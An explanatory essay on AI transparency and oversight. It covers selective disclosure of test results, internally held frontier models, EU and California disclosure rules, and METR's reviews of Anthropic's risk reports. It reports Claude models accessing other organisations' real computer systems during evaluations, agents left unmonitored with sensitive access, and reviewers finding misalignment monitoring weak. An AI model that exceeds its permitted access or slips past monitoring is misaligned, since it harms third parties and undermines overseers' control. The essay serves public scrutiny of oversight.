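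| What the reader learns | Probability if it succeeds half the time | Probability if it succeeds one time in ten | New probability that it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first try was good | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| At least one of ten tries was good | 0.999 | 0.651 | 61% |
| Exactly one of ten was good | 0.010 | 0.387 | 2% |
| Exactly five of ten were good | 0.246 | 0.001 | 99% |

The story is equally good in every row, yet depending on the row, a reader can end up nearly certain that the model is reliable or nearly certain that it isn't. Knowing the number of tries is enough to keep a reader from being much too confident, but it is far more useful to know how many succeeded, which companies publish less often. OpenAI did say that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects.

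Companies can also keep quiet about bad results, though in theory this shouldn't work. Suppose four companies have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50 and 30, and customers assume that a silent company has the average score of all the silent ones. If everyone is silent, that average is 60, so the company with 90 gains by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 50, so the company with 70 publishes too. The average then falls to 40, and the company with 50 publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers can guess that its score is low. The economist Paul Milgrom set out this kind of reasoning in a 1981 paper, *Good News and Bad News*.

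The reasoning doesn't hold for AI because outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run, so they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or has no result to hide. Companies also have good reasons for some secrecy, such as to avoid revealing unfixed software flaws.

Some AI companies do publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The prospect of outside scrutiny helped to uncover the fourth, from January, which Anthropic came across while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched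 about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other embarrassing disclosures from the company's August report, including that it trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run and left agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Admitting such failures makes the rest of a report more believable, much as Robert Boyle's accounts of failed experiments made his other results more believable. But readers still have to trust that the company hasn't left out something worse.

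### Models that stay inside

At the end of 2026 the leading laboratories had stronger models than any they had released. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's most capable model as of 15 July was an internal one it calls "Model 2". It was slightly better overall than Mythos 5, a successor to the model announced in April, though worse in some areas. The mathematicians who studied OpenAI's October proofs also couldn't use the model that produced them.

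In these cases outsiders knew that a stronger model existed, but they couldn't give it their own problems or see how often it failed. When progress is fast, even a short delay leaves a large gap between private and public models. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated, a company that waits eight months to release its best model has one that can complete tasks four times as long as the best public model can.

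The public also doesn't see how the company uses the model. Employees can use it to build the next one, which might speed up progress before outsiders notice. In a list that Mowshowitz summarises, the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Amodei called this ordinary business. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

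Outsiders would not have learned everything about research inside the company from a public launch, since users don't see how employees work. Outsiders need information about internal use as well as access to the model.

### Disclosure duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model crosses, or is certain to cross, the Act's threshold for computing power. They must also test these models, secure them, report incidents and reduce serious risks. Most detailed information goes to the Commission or to businesses that build on the model, while the public gets a summary of the training data. Companies that have signed the voluntary code of practice also agree to use outside evaluators in many cases.

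These duties mainly concern models that companies put on the market. Under the act's preamble, a model used purely for internal processes need not count as being on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear how this applies to a model that helps build a later product.

California's law, SB 53, deals with internal use more directly. Since January 2026 it has applied to developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and it places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large companies must publish a safety framework that covers internal use, and they must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law requires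 developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects certain employees who report dangers.

Californian officials may therefore learn about a model that the public doesn't know exists. But the summaries are exempt from public records requests, companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. The law also lets companies write their own frameworks. According to Calvin, Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. In October, Mowshowitz discussed a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal law that would have overridden significant parts of state law, so California's rules may change.

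### Government testers and METR

Government institutes can test a model without making it public, as the British AI Security Institute did with Mythos. They can also compare models from different companies, which no single developer is well placed to do. But their access is mostly voluntary, and the early access that Trump's June order asks for does little when a company never plans to release a model. Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened during evaluations, and the British institute reported another incident while testing Mythos 5.

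Testers are also running out of hard enough tests. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

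METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Its review of 20 October was about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. That reason will become less reassuring as models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read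 an internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

For this review, METR worked only from Anthropic's report and could not do its own investigation of the company. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it did neither, and METR says its conclusions didn't change. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that on 15 October Anthropic had announced much wider access for a six-person METR team, with company hardware, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff.

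In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to restrain it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR's critical reviews suggest that its social ties haven't silenced it. They don't show that it can restrain Anthropic, because METR can publish a warning about a model but can't delay it.

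In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra says companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. If the evidence were public, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, other companies could copy safety measures that work, and readers could tell a good evaluator from a lenient one.

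The wider access given in October showed how hard this is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a serious concern, since evidence of how AI speeds up research may also teach rivals how to do it. But the redactions meant that outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement, although Cotra had hoped they could form their own.
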